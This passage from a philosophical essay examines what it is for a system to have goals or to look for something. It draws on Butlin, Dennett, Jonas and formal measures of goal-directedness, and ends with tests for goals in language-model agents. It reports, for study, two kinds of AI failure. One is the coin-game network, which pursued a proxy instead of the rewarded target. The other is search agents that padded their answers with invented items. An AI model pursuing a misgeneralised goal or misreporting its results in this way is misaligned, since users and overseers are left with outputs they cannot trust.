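Butlin thinks that what AlexNet lacks is any use for consequences. The label for one picture has nothing to do with which picture comes next, so there is nothing to gain by giving one answer in order to get somewhere. At the fork there is. He proposes that something is an agent if and only if:

1. a process that involves learning has led it, at least some of the time, to respond to different inputs with different outputs, and
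2. information about how outputs affect later inputs influences this process, which works to increase a certain kind of feedback over a whole stretch of interaction.

On his account, all agents in this sense have goals, and nothing else does. Selection and learning can give functions to the parts of many things, but a goal belongs to a whole system, because the whole system makes the sequence of moves that leads to the reward.

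The second condition matters most when two systems behave alike. Supervised learning on recordings of the fork program could produce a copycat that also goes right. In a sense the copycat goes right because of the chest, since the chest explains the recordings, so Wright's two conditions seem to give it the same goal as the original. Butlin denies that it has a goal, because only the origin of its training data depended on where going right leads. The copycat would have learned to go right just as well if going right had led into a wall.

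His account also implies that a program planning a route on a map it was given is not an agent, because it hasn't learned anything. So A\*, which compares where the roads lead, has no goal, while the fork program, which looks up two numbers and takes the larger, has one. Someone who associates seeking with considering possibilities will want to reverse these two judgments. A program that has stopped learning is still an agent, because its past learning explains what it does.

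A language model that has only learned to predict the next word isn't an agent by this standard, because its predictions during training did not affect the text it received next. Butlin noted in 2022 that developers were also improving some models by reinforcement learning, using people's ratings of their replies. Whether this training makes a model an agent seems to depend on what we count as one output. If an output is a whole reply, which is rated immediately, the model is like a gambler choosing among slot machines. Butlin says that systems that solve such problems are not generally agents, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. If each word is an output, earlier words do change that situation. The agent looking for the lease is a better candidate if its developers rewarded it for completing whole tasks, because the folder it opens determines what it reads before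 its next choice.

This could give a machine a goal that a programmer didn't simply write in as a rule, but it doesn't yet show that the machine is looking for anything. Butlin says he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act towards a goal instead of out of habit. The fork program shows why this matters, because by the test Dickinson used on rats, it goes right out of habit. Suppose that after long training we empty the chest, put the program directly in the room with it, and let it discover there that the chest is now worthless. Back at the fork, it will still go right the first time, because its estimate of 9 for that move hasn't changed.

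Another kind of reinforcement learner stores what each move leads to and works out the best sequence of moves when it has to choose. That program would take the gem as soon as it had learned about the chest. Both kinds of learner have goals on Butlin's account, but the one that looks ahead is more like a woman who stops looking under the cushions when she hears that her keys are in the car.

### The coin at the end of the level

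At the fork, the chest is both what the programmer rewards and what the program reaches. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a case in which a network reached something other than what had been rewarded. They trained the network by reinforcement learning on a game in which a character runs and jumps through a level and earns a reward by touching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the network moved the character past it to the end of the level. The network was small by present standards, but the example is still useful because we know exactly what earned the reward.

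During training, running to the right tended to bring about three things: reaching the end, touching the coin and getting the reward. Applying Wright's account means asking which of these explains why the network now runs to the right. If the coin had been missing in training, reaching the end would have brought no reward and the habit would not have formed. If the coin had been somewhere else, training would have favoured going there. So the coin explains the behaviour better than the end. But by the same reasoning, the reward explains it better than the coin, because a coin that brought no reward would have had no effect either.

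| Where the account looks for the goal | What the goal is | What running past the coin is |
|---|---|---|
| The designers' intention | The coin | A failure |
| Flexible and persistent behaviour | The end of the level | A success |
| Wright's "because" | The coin or the reward | A failure |
| Butlin's sensitivity to reward | The reward | A failure |

Both verdicts have a problem. If the network's goal is the end of the level, it has done nothing wrong, and we have to explain the failure by referring to its designers. If its goal is the coin, it passes what it is seeking without stopping, and we would not believe that a woman was looking for her keys if she walked past them in plain view every time.

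An idea from biology makes the second verdict a little easier to accept. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, argue that living things respond to *markers* for what they need to deal with, not to the thing itself. Platelets, for example, help blood clot after an injury, but they cannot detect injuries. They react to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that an injury usually exposes. The same sequence on a fatty deposit in an artery can set off a clot where there is no injury, and the clot may block the artery. Nobody concludes from this that the goal of clotting is to respond to collagen. Similarly, the end of the level may have been the network's marker for the coin, in which case the network made a mistake when the coin was no longer there.

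Animals also rely on markers to know when to stop. Food takes hours to reach the tissues that need it, so an animal that ate until those tissues had enough would badly overeat. A stretched stomach is one of the signals that end a meal much sooner. Since animals routinely stop at a stand-in for success, a machine's goal test is no worse for checking one too.

But we can't use the idea of a marker to work out what the network was after. Hill and colleagues count one thing as a marker for another only if the organism's behaviour is directed at that other thing. So before calling anything a marker for the coin, we would have to know that the network was after the coin.

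An animal's later behaviour can help show what it was seeking. Hill and colleagues describe 2025 research on *C. elegans*, a tiny worm that feeds on bacteria. Some harmful bacteria smell like food, and the worms approach them at first but learn from experience to avoid the smell. Their response changes even though the bacteria don't, as we would expect if the smell mattered to the worm as a sign of something to eat. The network in the coin game could also learn to go to the coin, but only if someone restarted its training and kept rewarding it for coins. The system can therefore discover its mistake if we count the training procedure as part of it. The finished network can't do so alone, and its behaviour gives us little reason to call the missed coin a mistake *of its own*.

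### Serving a purpose and having one

In 1953 the philosopher Hans Jonas accused the cyberneticians of confusing serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo serves the navy's purpose, but that doesn't mean it has a purpose of its own, however well it steers, and on this view feedback could not have given it one.

Nahas traces the distinction through Aristotle and Kant, who contrasted the purpose that a knife gets from its maker or user with the purposiveness of living things. For Kant, each part of an organism is both a means and an end for the other parts. Jonas connected purpose with need. A machine that is switched off still exists and can be restarted a year later, but an animal has to keep taking in food and renewing itself to survive. Food therefore matters to the animal in a way that a ship doesn't matter to a torpedo, which is destroyed when it hits its target.

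On Jonas's view, the network in the coin game has no goal, so it was a mistake to ask which goal it has. His view also gives a better answer about the replica of the woman. The replica is alive and has needs from her first moment, whatever her history, while neither of the two identical networks needs to win.

Barandiaran and Rama give a present-day account of this kind in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. They hold that the heart's function is to pump blood because the rest of the body depends on its doing so, and the heart depends on the rest of the body in turn. They extend this to behaviour. A habit sustains itself, as a river deepens the bed that carries it, and a person's many habits support or disturb one another. A goal is a tension within this web of habits that shapes behaviour. The person need not be able to reach it, and a musician may train for years to play in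 a famous concert hall that has since been demolished.

They also set out minimal requirements for purposeful behaviour. A system need not encounter every situation on the list, but it must be one that would respond suitably if it did. The last column shows what an artificial system would need to meet each requirement.

| Requirement | In living things | In an artificial system |
|---|---|---|
| The goal shapes the start | A walker who comes across a 50-euro note was not walking in order to find it, but does bend down in order to pick it up | A state connected with the goal that helps to start the activity |
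| The system adjusts on the way | It corrects for small disturbances and changes its method at obstacles | Feedback and more than one method |
| Success leads on to something | Having bought the drink, a guest goes back to the party to find a glass | Other goals, to which this one contributes |
| Failure has consequences | It tries again, changes its method, or gives up and turns to something that makes sense in view of its other goals | Failures that change what it does next |
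| The goals are its own | They ultimately help to maintain the organisation to which they belong | An organisation that would break down without its own activity |

Barandiaran and Rama test the requirements on a search that goes wrong. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and an infant of 8 to 12 months finds it each time. The adult then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a few seconds' delay, the infant often searches at A again. This resembles the network running to the end of the level, since both repeat what worked before. But experimenters have seen infants look at the people around them more often right after a failed search, as if they had expected something else. Some infants search correctly after a few more trials. Psychologists have told Barandiaran and Rama that an infant who finds nothing at A sometimes goes directly on to B. These responses to failure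 are good evidence that the infant was looking for the toy and not just reaching for A. If the network stays at the end of the level when there is no coin, we have no such evidence that it was looking for the coin.

An office agent could meet the first four requirements at least in part. If asked for the Bristol lease, it may try another folder when the first is empty, search old emails when it runs out of folders, and draft a letter once it has found the lease. Barandiaran and Rama would warn against accepting too little. An observer may call it success when a robot halts at the end of its instructions, but halting there may make no difference to the robot. Recording a failure isn't enough either if the record has no further effect.

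The last requirement is the hardest for the agent to meet. If it never finds the lease, its network stays on the disk unchanged. A robot that returns to its charger comes a little closer, since its later activity depends on what it does now. But when its battery runs down it is only switched off, and Jonas would not count this as having something to lose. To satisfy Jonas, the robot would probably have to be made of parts that it must constantly rebuild. Under the account of habits, it might be enough if the robot's skills faded without use and many of them depended on one another. Barandiaran and Rama do not say that such a robot would qualify, and they hold that designers and users typically assign the purposes of artefacts from outside.

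It is unclear why this last requirement should matter to *looking for* something. A woman may spend an evening looking for a missing jigsaw piece that she does not need in order to live. Barandiaran and Rama can answer that the search helps to maintain her habits and identity, not necessarily her body. That makes their view more plausible, but then it is hard to think of a human search that would *not* count as maintaining somebody's identity. Self-sacrifice also shows that a person can pursue something at the cost of everything that sustains her.

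Hill and colleagues avoid some of these problems by claiming only that organisms have *some* survival goals, such as getting enough food, and that these goals set a standard by which actions can come too early, too late or in response to the wrong thing. Their account doesn't require beliefs, desires or even having a goal, so it can include clotting, although platelets aren't looking for wounds. Being alive may therefore explain how something can make mistakes that aren't merely mistakes by our standards, but looking for something requires more than being alive.

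### Does it matter whether the machine is alive?

McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, think that whether a thing is alive doesn't settle whether it has goals. They start from persistence and plasticity and ask what makes them possible. They answer that something large, which they call a field, surrounds and guides something small. Sound from a ship fills the water around a homing torpedo, so the torpedo can correct its course wherever it strays. A dung beetle rolling its ball away from the dung heap at night uses the Milky Way to keep to a straight line. An old mechanical watch has no such guidance and runs slow until someone resets it, but a watch that receives the time from a phone corrects itself.

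For McShea and Babcock, goal-directedness doesn't depend on being alive. Even the marble in the bowl is goal-directed to a small degree, since gravity guides it. A beetle is much more so because it has nested fields and many guided processes running at once. They therefore expect a continuous range, perhaps with interesting cases between the marble and the bacterium. They ask people who reserve purpose for life to explain why it should have appeared exactly when life did. They also object that self-maintenance covers too little. A hurricane keeps itself going without being alive, and an embryo turns into something new as well as maintaining itself.

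A defender of Jonas's view can answer the question about timing by saying that ends and life began together because having ends consists in having to keep oneself in existence. The hurricane is a better objection, because it maintains itself but nobody thinks it wants anything. Barandiaran and Rama would probably reply that a hurricane doesn't meet their other requirements, because it can't change its method or respond to failure.

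Field theory also has trouble with the most typical cases of looking. In a silent sea no sound reaches the torpedo, and keys that have melted in an incinerator emit no field. McShea and Babcock suggest that fields in the brain may be involved in what people want, and these could be present when the keys are not. But much then depends on what makes a field in the brain a desire for keys, and a general theory of guidance does not explain that. Hill and colleagues add that a field alone doesn't direct an animal, because worms with different experience respond differently to the same bacteria.

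McShea and Babcock show that a machine can steer persistently towards a target without being alive. Barandiaran and Rama could agree, because they allow that artefacts "may be said to be goal-directed" towards ends that people have given them, but they deny that those ends are the artefact's own. An engineer could make the torpedo harder to shake off, and McShea and Babcock might then rate it as more goal-directed, but it still wouldn't need the ship.

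## Attributing goals because they predict behaviour

Daniel Dennett held that a thing has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it had them is a reliable way to predict what it does. What the thing is made of, how it came about and what it has to lose don't matter, so on his view it makes no difference whether the torpedo needs the ship.

### Three ways to predict a chess program

A woman playing chess against her laptop has just left her queen undefended where the program's bishop can take it. She wants to predict the program's next move, and Dennett described three strategies she could use.

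She could start from the physics. If she knew the voltage at every point in the laptop and had an enormous amount of time, she could calculate each later state of the circuits until she reached the move that would appear on the screen. Dennett called this the physical stance. It always works in principle, but in practice nobody could use it to predict even one move.

Or she could read the program and assume that the laptop runs it correctly. Suppose the program looks four moves ahead, adds up the value of the pieces left on the board and picks the move with the best total. She could predict its move by working through the same steps on paper. This is the design stance, and it fails when the laptop or program malfunctions.

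Using the intentional stance, she ignores how the program works. She assumes that it wants to win and knows the rules and the position, and predicts that it will take the queen. A child who plays chess could make the same prediction in a second. She can predict the program's move more precisely when only one move avoids checkmate than in a quiet position with a dozen reasonable moves.

According to Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in quantity with this third strategy really does have beliefs and desires. To show that attributing them is more than a convenience, he imagined Martians who can predict everything on Earth from physics alone. They foresee exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move when he orders shares, but if they know only that, they miss that he could have placed the order in many other ways with the same effect on the market. They could similarly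 predict the voltages in the laptop without noticing that a different program on a different machine would also have taken the queen. Dennett later proposed that a pattern in data is real if there is a shorter way to describe the data than listing them item by item.

Daniel Dennett didn't require a system's beliefs and desires to be stored anywhere in it. He once heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, although it wasn't written in any line of the program's code. Jerry Fodor thought that having a goal requires an internal representation of it, so he would have to say that the programmer was speaking loosely.

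Dennett's view suggests that something is looking for an object if we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it wants to find the object and doesn't know where the object is. On that basis, we expect the woman who has lost her keys to try likely places first and to stop when a neighbour holds the keys up at the window. The prediction works just as well if the keys have melted. Dennett's view also fits the case of Lois Lane, because we predict her movements from what she believes about Superman.

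Attributing a goal is less useful for predicting what a torpedo that homes on sound will do. The rule "turn towards the louder hydrophone" is as short as saying that the torpedo wants to hit a submarine and believes there is one on the louder side, and the rule also predicts that it will chase a decoy. We could say that the torpedo mistakes the decoy for a submarine, but we need the rule to know when it will make such mistakes, and once we have the rule, the desire for a submarine adds nothing.

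### McCarthy's thermostat

The computer scientist John McCarthy was more willing to attribute beliefs and goals to simple machines. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he said that a thermostat can have three beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is all right. He also attributed to it the goal that the room should be all right, but no opinions about anything else and no belief that it has beliefs.

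McCarthy held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. The beliefs he ascribed to a thermostat come from observation, don't contradict one another and lead it to act in ways that suit its goal. He admitted that we gain little by ascribing them, since we already know how thermostats work. He thought such ascriptions were most useful for things whose structure we know very incompletely.

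Even so, he found attributing beliefs to thermostats useful with his own heating system. When it was too hot upstairs, he could ask whether one thermostat wrongly believed that the rooms were cold or another wrongly believed that the water was cold. In fact, a valve had stuck and neither thermostat was mistaken. The question made sense without knowing how either thermostat measured temperature, and it would have made as much sense for thermostats of a different design.

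But talk of beliefs also makes it harder to say what a faulty machine wants. A thermostat set to 20 degrees whose sensor has drifted may hold the room at 26. Perhaps it wants 20 and believes the room is six degrees cooler than it is, or perhaps it wants 26 and its belief is true. Both pairs of belief and desire fit everything it does. Dennett advised starting from the assumption that a system believes what it ought to, given what it can perceive. That doesn't settle the question, because it is unclear whether a thermostat with a bad sensor ought to get the temperature right. We prefer the first description because we take the design stance, relying on the dial and our knowledge of what thermostats are for.

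### Fact, bias or useful heuristic

Okasha asks whether biologists who attribute goals to living things are stating objective facts, showing an anthropomorphic bias or using a valuable heuristic. Dennett's view is hard to place among these.

Piping plovers act as if they have a broken wing when a predator approaches their young. The display changes with the predator's position and movements, and the biologist Carolyn Ristau argued that the best explanation is that the bird wants to lead the intruder away. Her claim could be literally true, describing a state inside the bird. It could be a mistake, because psychologists have found that people see purposes where there are none from an early age. Or it could be a helpful way of talking. When evolutionary biologists say that a rat kills her malformed young because she doesn't want to waste resources on them, they may mean only that the behaviour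 evolved because it saved resources.

Okasha defends this last practice and explains when it stops working. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke must enter a sheep to complete its life cycle. A biologist who treats the ant as one agent trying to survive and reproduce will predict its foraging correctly but not its evening climb. Attributing goals to an organism works only if its traits mostly serve a single overall goal. Since they usually do, Okasha thinks the practice captures "a real pattern in nature" that a list of each trait's function would leave out.

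Okasha describes Dennett as asking only whether it is heuristically useful to take the intentional stance. But Dennett also thought that if the stance is useful enough, there is no further fact about whether the thing really has intentional states. John Searle would answer that the thing still has only as-if intentionality. Okasha points out that if something behaves in every way as if it had real intentionality, by definition no experiment could show that it doesn't. He also thinks Dennett may well be right that there is no sharp line between real and as-if intentionality, though there could still be clear cases of each.

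### A goal for every behaviour

If having a goal means only that some goal fits what a thing does, then everything has one. Economists and computer scientists represent a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome or course of events. Let *h*\* be everything that a system actually does, from beginning to end, and define

*u*(*h*) = 1 if *h* is *h*\*, and 0 otherwise

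The system scores 1, the highest score available, so it maximises *u*. This is true of any kind of system. A stone in a field, for example, maximises the function that rewards lying exactly there. Whatever it does, any system also maximises a function that gives every course of events the same score.

Dennett joked that one could say the lectern at which he was speaking believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. The lectern's behaviour would fit that belief and desire, but we already knew it would stay where it was, so attributing them lets us predict nothing new.

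His answer was that the attribution must not only fit the behaviour but also predict it better, or more simply, than a description without goals. Suppose a mouse comes to 20 forks, and at each one a coin toss determines whether there is cheese on the left or the right. Recording its choices as a list of lefts and rights takes 20 bits, one for each. If the mouse took the cheese every time, someone who knows where the cheese was can replace the list with the words "it went to the cheese". The same words would describe 20,000 forks, and they also predict the next choice. The function *u*, by contrast, has to contain the whole list, and it doesn't predict the choice at fork 21.

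MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, treat this as a problem that any measure of goals has to solve. They let the researcher limit what the utility function can depend on, for example positions in a maze but not the moves themselves, instead of penalising complicated utility functions. This restriction matters a great deal for language models because, if the utility function can depend on the text the model produces, any model that always gives the same output for the same input gets the highest possible score, however aimless the text.

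### A mouse at a fork

MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness by how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing blindly. Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 to the mouse, and missing it is worth −1.

To turn this into a prediction, they need to say what a mouse with that goal would do. It would be too strict to expect it never to go wrong. So for every level of success a mouse could have, they take the most random behaviour that would achieve that level, which avoids building in any other assumptions about the mouse. This gives a family of imaginary mice that go towards the cheese with probability

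e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

β represents how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. If β is 0, the mouse chooses at random. As β grows, the probability that the mouse goes for the cheese approaches 1. If β is negative, the mouse tends to avoid the cheese.

We then find the member of the family that best predicts the real mouse. If the real mouse takes the cheese branch with probability 0.9, the best match also has probability 0.9, which makes β about 1.1. To score a prediction, we take the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, and average over what the mouse does. In bits:

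- For the matching mouse: 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.47
- For a blind guess: log₂ 0.5 = −1
- The difference: −0.47 − (−1) = 0.53

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figures are about 0.69 times the values in bits. For a mouse that succeeds with probability 0.8, they report 0.19, which is 0.28 bits.

| Probability of going to the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|
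| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 |

The scores for separate choices add up, so a mouse that goes to the cheese at nine out of ten forks like this one scores 5.3 bits. This total measures evidence, meaning that the sequence of choices is about 40 times as probable for a mouse that pursues cheese with 90% reliability as for one that chooses at random.

In the last row of the table, a mouse that avoids the cheese scores as high as one that pursues it. The measure reflects how unlikely it is that the mouse's record with cheese is an accident, whether that record is good or bad. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a negative sign to behaviour that does worse than chance. But the sign would not always show what the system was after. An infant who saw an adult hide a toy at place B and keeps searching at A does worse than chance, but nobody thinks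 the infant is avoiding the toy. To explain the search, we have to suppose that the infant has a false belief about where the toy is, which the fork model cannot represent.

The researchers also tested their measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. As they made the agent choose at random more often, its score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, and had the agent behave optimally each time. Its score for the enlarged goal fell, because doing well is weaker evidence of a goal when more behaviours do well. But the score stayed high when a program searched for the utility function that fitted best, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if only those were its goal.

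Attributing goals because they predict behaviour is awkward when the seeking is unspecific. A farmer who would accept any sound horse goes to the nearest one, and judging only by his path, we would say he wanted that particular horse. To find out whether he did, we would have to move the horse and see whether he followed it.

Another result makes it harder to distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices are connected to a target only through an intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the target, using the best utility function for each. In their example, a system directed at an outcome next week must also be directed at something tomorrow. This helps engineers, who needn't wait a week for evidence. But it also means that if a woman opens a drawer to find her keys, we can't use the highest score to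 tell whether she is after the keys or the open drawer.

### No cheese in the maze

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that the measure has a problem when the maze contains no cheese. No path is then better than any other, so wandering at random does as well as a methodical search.

MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system always scores zero for something it can't affect. They count this as a strength, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that it may deal with their example of a stone that craves cheese. But a mouse that checks every corner of the empty maze also scores zero, and so does one that goes to sleep. Rajcic and Søgaard add that zero is the highest score any mouse could get there. They conclude that the measure can't show that the mouse lacks the goal, only that all behaviour is equally directed at the missing cheese.

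The least disputed feature of looking for something is that it may not be there, and a measure that gives every search for an absent object the same score as sleep fails to capture this. The obvious repair is to put the same mouse into mazes that do contain cheese. If it goes to the cheese there, that is evidence that it was looking for cheese in the empty maze. We could do the same with breadth-first search by putting the deleted place G back on the map. This repair relies on what the system *would* do, so it brings back some of the difficulties we met with the cat at the mousehole. They seem less serious when measuring evidence for a goal than when defining what a goal is.

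### Agents and devices

Predicting behaviour better than blind guessing is a very weak test of whether to attribute a goal. If we treat the direction in which a marble rolls as its choice, "it wants to get to the bottom of the bowl" predicts that choice far better than chance. The law of gravity does too, and it also predicts how fast the marble will go.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare goals with a stronger rival. They describe a system either as a device, which responds to its inputs according to a rule, or as an agent, which acts to get as much as it can of some quantity. Both descriptions start with a probability of one half. If *D* is the average probability that the possible devices give to the observed behaviour, and *A* is the average for the possible agents, then

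probability that the system is an agent = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

Each average gives more weight to some possibilities than to others. We can't guarantee a good result by allowing every rule we can think of. One of those rules will fit the behaviour perfectly, but it will carry very little weight because the weight is spread over so many.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices could use only the triangle's last move and the contents of the square in front of it, but that still allowed more than 100 trillion rules. The agents' goal was to reach one of the balloons, and they sometimes made a wrong move. The last column of the table converts the paper's logarithms into ordinary ratios.

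| What the triangle did | Better description | How many times more probable it made the path |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 900 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 were enough | Agent | Nearly 100,000 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 |

When the triangle followed the walls, the rule "turn right at a wall" predicted its path much better than the assumption that it wanted to avoid them, so the triangle counted as a device.

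Another path led towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description was better when the agents had to keep one goal throughout, but the agent description became far better when Orseau and colleagues let them change goals occasionally. This helps with the man who looks for his umbrella for a minute and then sits down with a newspaper. He did badly on Nagel's persistence test, but here he only has to persist long enough for a goal to predict his steps better than a rule does.

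The paper also discusses three of Dennett's examples informally. A falling stone is a device, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it falls in a curve. A thermostat is borderline because the two descriptions are about equally simple. The third example is the network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The network plays well even without searching ahead. "It wants to win" is a much simpler description than an account of how the network works, which would have to list a vast number of connection strengths.

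These comparisons seem to capture why people hesitate over thermostats and not over stones. But the researchers limited the possible goals to four that they chose themselves. Without that limit, the test would again have to deal with functions like *u*. The agents' mistakes were also random, whereas a beginner at chess makes systematic ones, and may lose her queen to the same trap three times in an evening while trying hard to win.

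### Does the goal depend on who is watching?

Orseau and colleagues call the result of their test a subjective probability because it depends on the observer's knowledge and biases. Rajcic and Søgaard go further, concluding that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, these measurements show only how well a system fits the framework someone has chosen to describe it, and two people's different interpretations can be equally valid.

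They ask what exactly the mouse wants. It might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and we can always make the description more detailed. They also imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. If its goal is still cheese, then part of what makes cheese its goal is outside the mouse.

A second mouse makes the first harder to predict. If the two are competing, a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To predict what it will do, we have to work out what it expects the other mouse to expect, and so on. Rajcic and Søgaard say this calculation soon becomes too large to carry out, and that the fork model avoids the problem only by assuming the other mouse makes no difference.

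I would separate two kinds of dependence here.

The score depends on the description we choose, but this is mostly harmless. Once we have settled on a goal and on what to measure, the 0.9 mouse scores 0.53 bits no matter who does the calculation, just as a car has a definite speed relative to the road. Someone who chooses a bad description will also find that her predictions are poor.

It is more troubling that, on this view, whether something has a goal depends on the observer's abilities. Dennett's Martians can predict the behaviour of the woman with the lost keys from physics alone, so they gain nothing by supposing that she wants her keys, but it would be absurd to conclude that she isn't looking for them. Orseau and colleagues encounter a version of this problem in their mathematics. For an observer with unlimited computing time, describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed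 amount of extra length, because one program can work out any agent's behaviour from its goal. They suggest also counting the time a description takes to run, but then whether something is an agent depends partly on how much weight we give to time.

Dennett can reply that the pattern is there whether or not the Martians use it. They could check that she would have stopped if the keys had turned up in her coat, and that she would have tried the car next. This seems right, but it changes the account. A pattern in what she does and would do now makes it true that she is looking, and the attribution's usefulness to any particular observer is only a sign of that pattern.

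### A machine that only looks up its moves

The chess endgame table forces checkmate wherever it can, so we can predict its moves extremely well by taking the intentional stance. It should count as wanting to win by the same reasoning as AlphaGo's network, since the table is enormous and its goal can be described briefly. Many people find this hard to accept of a machine that only looks up stored moves.

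Ned Block used a similar machine as an objection to all theories based only on behaviour. He imagined a computer that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and answers by looking up the next line. It would talk like an intelligent person, but he thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster. The chess tables avoid the objection that nobody could build such a machine, because they already exist for positions with seven pieces or fewer, whereas there are far too many sensible conversations to store.

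A better reply is to predict the machine's behaviour in more circumstances. *Discovering Agents* describes a test based on whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be the right size to reduce the flow of water through a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. If we changed the rules of chess so that a player won by being checkmated, a person who wanted to win would start trying to be checkmated. A search program would do the same once someone changed its test for a win. The table player would go on delivering checkmate and losing, so "it wants to win" predicts its behaviour well only under the original rules.

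Block could add a second table for the new rules, and a third for the next change. A large enough table can handle any fixed list of circumstances, so behaviour in those circumstances can't rule out that the system is a table. Anyone who is sure that even the largest table wants nothing must be relying on something about its internal workings or its history.

Examining a system's internals doesn't easily reveal its goals either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks of sorting points into groups. They then trained a classifier to identify which task a network had learned from its connection strengths, and it did no better than chance. They conclude that goals have no unique internal signature, since many different arrangements can serve the same goal. The experiment is weak evidence for this. Sorting points is not obviously a goal, and on Butlin's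 account it isn't one. The connection strengths also determine how a network sorts any new point, so they must contain information about its task even if this classifier couldn't extract it.

### What chatbots want

Dennett's view is a form of interpretationism, which Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply to language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*. They first defend the idea that a language model, like a library or a photocopier, passes on what people have written. Even its new sentences could get their meaning from the human texts it was trained on.

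But a model can also seem to refer to something new. Suppose a chatbot makes up a name for a file it has just created and then uses the name to talk about the file. No earlier author used that name for that file, so the chatbot does not seem to have borrowed the reference from anyone. One explanation is that it intended the name to refer to the file. According to interpretationism, it has such intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well.

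Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires, even if they aren't conscious or intelligent. An interpretationist can therefore say that a chatbot wants to help a user without thinking that it feels disappointed when it fails. Jonas would say that this account leaves out the feeling that makes wanting matter.

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, considering both their internal representations and their dispositions to act. It surveys several theories of what makes an internal state a representation, and argues that language models meet key conditions of each. If this is right, a chatbot has a better claim to a mind than a table of stored conversations does. But a model could represent leases, folders and offices without wanting any of them.

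Interpretationists also have to say *which* desires a chatbot has. The hypothesis that it wants to be helpful predicts much of its behaviour as an office assistant, but so does the hypothesis that it continues a text as a helpful assistant would. The second seems to attribute no desires to the chatbot, though to use it we still have to work out what a helpful assistant would want and do. Those desires may belong only to a character, as Hamlet's belong to Hamlet and not to the actor. We can tell an actor's desires from his character's by observing him offstage. For a chatbot, we would have to find circumstances in which the two hypotheses predict different behaviour, and it isn't obvious what those would be.

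The same applies to the agent looking for the signed Bristol lease. "It wants the signed lease" and "it wants something the manager will accept" both predict that it will search likely folders and keep going when they are empty. After eleven queries and four empty folders, we have no reason to prefer one to the other. We would have one if the agent found an unsigned draft in the fifth folder and we saw whether it kept searching.

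## Tests for goals in language-model agents

If the agent looking for the Bristol lease found an unsigned draft, it would have to stop or keep searching. Researchers can easily set up such situations for language-model agents and repeat them many times. They can also examine what happens inside the model as it selects its next action.

### What the agent does

The agent starts with the manager's request and a list of tools, such as one that searches for files and one that opens them. It sends a query, reads the results and perhaps opens a promising file. It may then send another query or give an answer, which ends the run. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) describes web research agents as usually choosing a direction, collecting evidence with tools and putting together an answer.

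A programmer writes the goal test for A\*. In a simple language-model agent, the network that chooses the queries also decides when to stop, and the manager's request may be the only statement of what counts as success.

Developers often tell agents how to search. The prompt for *DAGent* (2026), a research agent, includes instructions to broaden the search, try alternative keywords, and check findings before writing an answer. The agent may persist only because of these instructions. But if a manager gave the same advice to an assistant sent to find a lease, the assistant would still be looking for the lease. Whether each step depends on the results of earlier ones matters more, and we can test this by changing what the agent finds and seeing whether its next steps change.

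| What we change | What we would expect if the agent is looking for the signed lease |
|---|---|
| We lock the folder it is about to open | It tries another route, such as old emails |
| We put the signed lease in the first folder | It stops there |
| We name an unsigned draft "Signed lease, final" | It opens the file, sees that there is no signature and carries on |
| We delete the signed lease | It tries the likely places, then reports that it can't find it |

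Passing all four tests would be much better evidence of a goal than passing one, because an agent could pass one by following a simple rule. For example, an agent that always returned the first lease it opened would stop correctly in the second test but fail the third.

### Stopping, changing route and reporting failure

Agents often misjudge when a search is complete. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) tests them on questions that call for a complete set of answers. Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent had an F1 score of 81.90%, but gave exactly the right set only 66.09% of the time. The F1 score combines the share of correct items that the agent found with the share of its listed items that were correct, so an agent that lists all ten correct items and two wrong ones still scores about 91%. Some agents missed obscure items. Others found every item but did not recognise that they had, and then added invented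 items or strayed into related topics.

It would be strange for a woman to keep looking for her keys while holding them. But police looking for everyone who was in a room may have found them all without knowing it, because nothing shows them which witness is the last. Mistakes about when a list is complete are therefore weaker evidence against an aim than ignoring a single lease would be.

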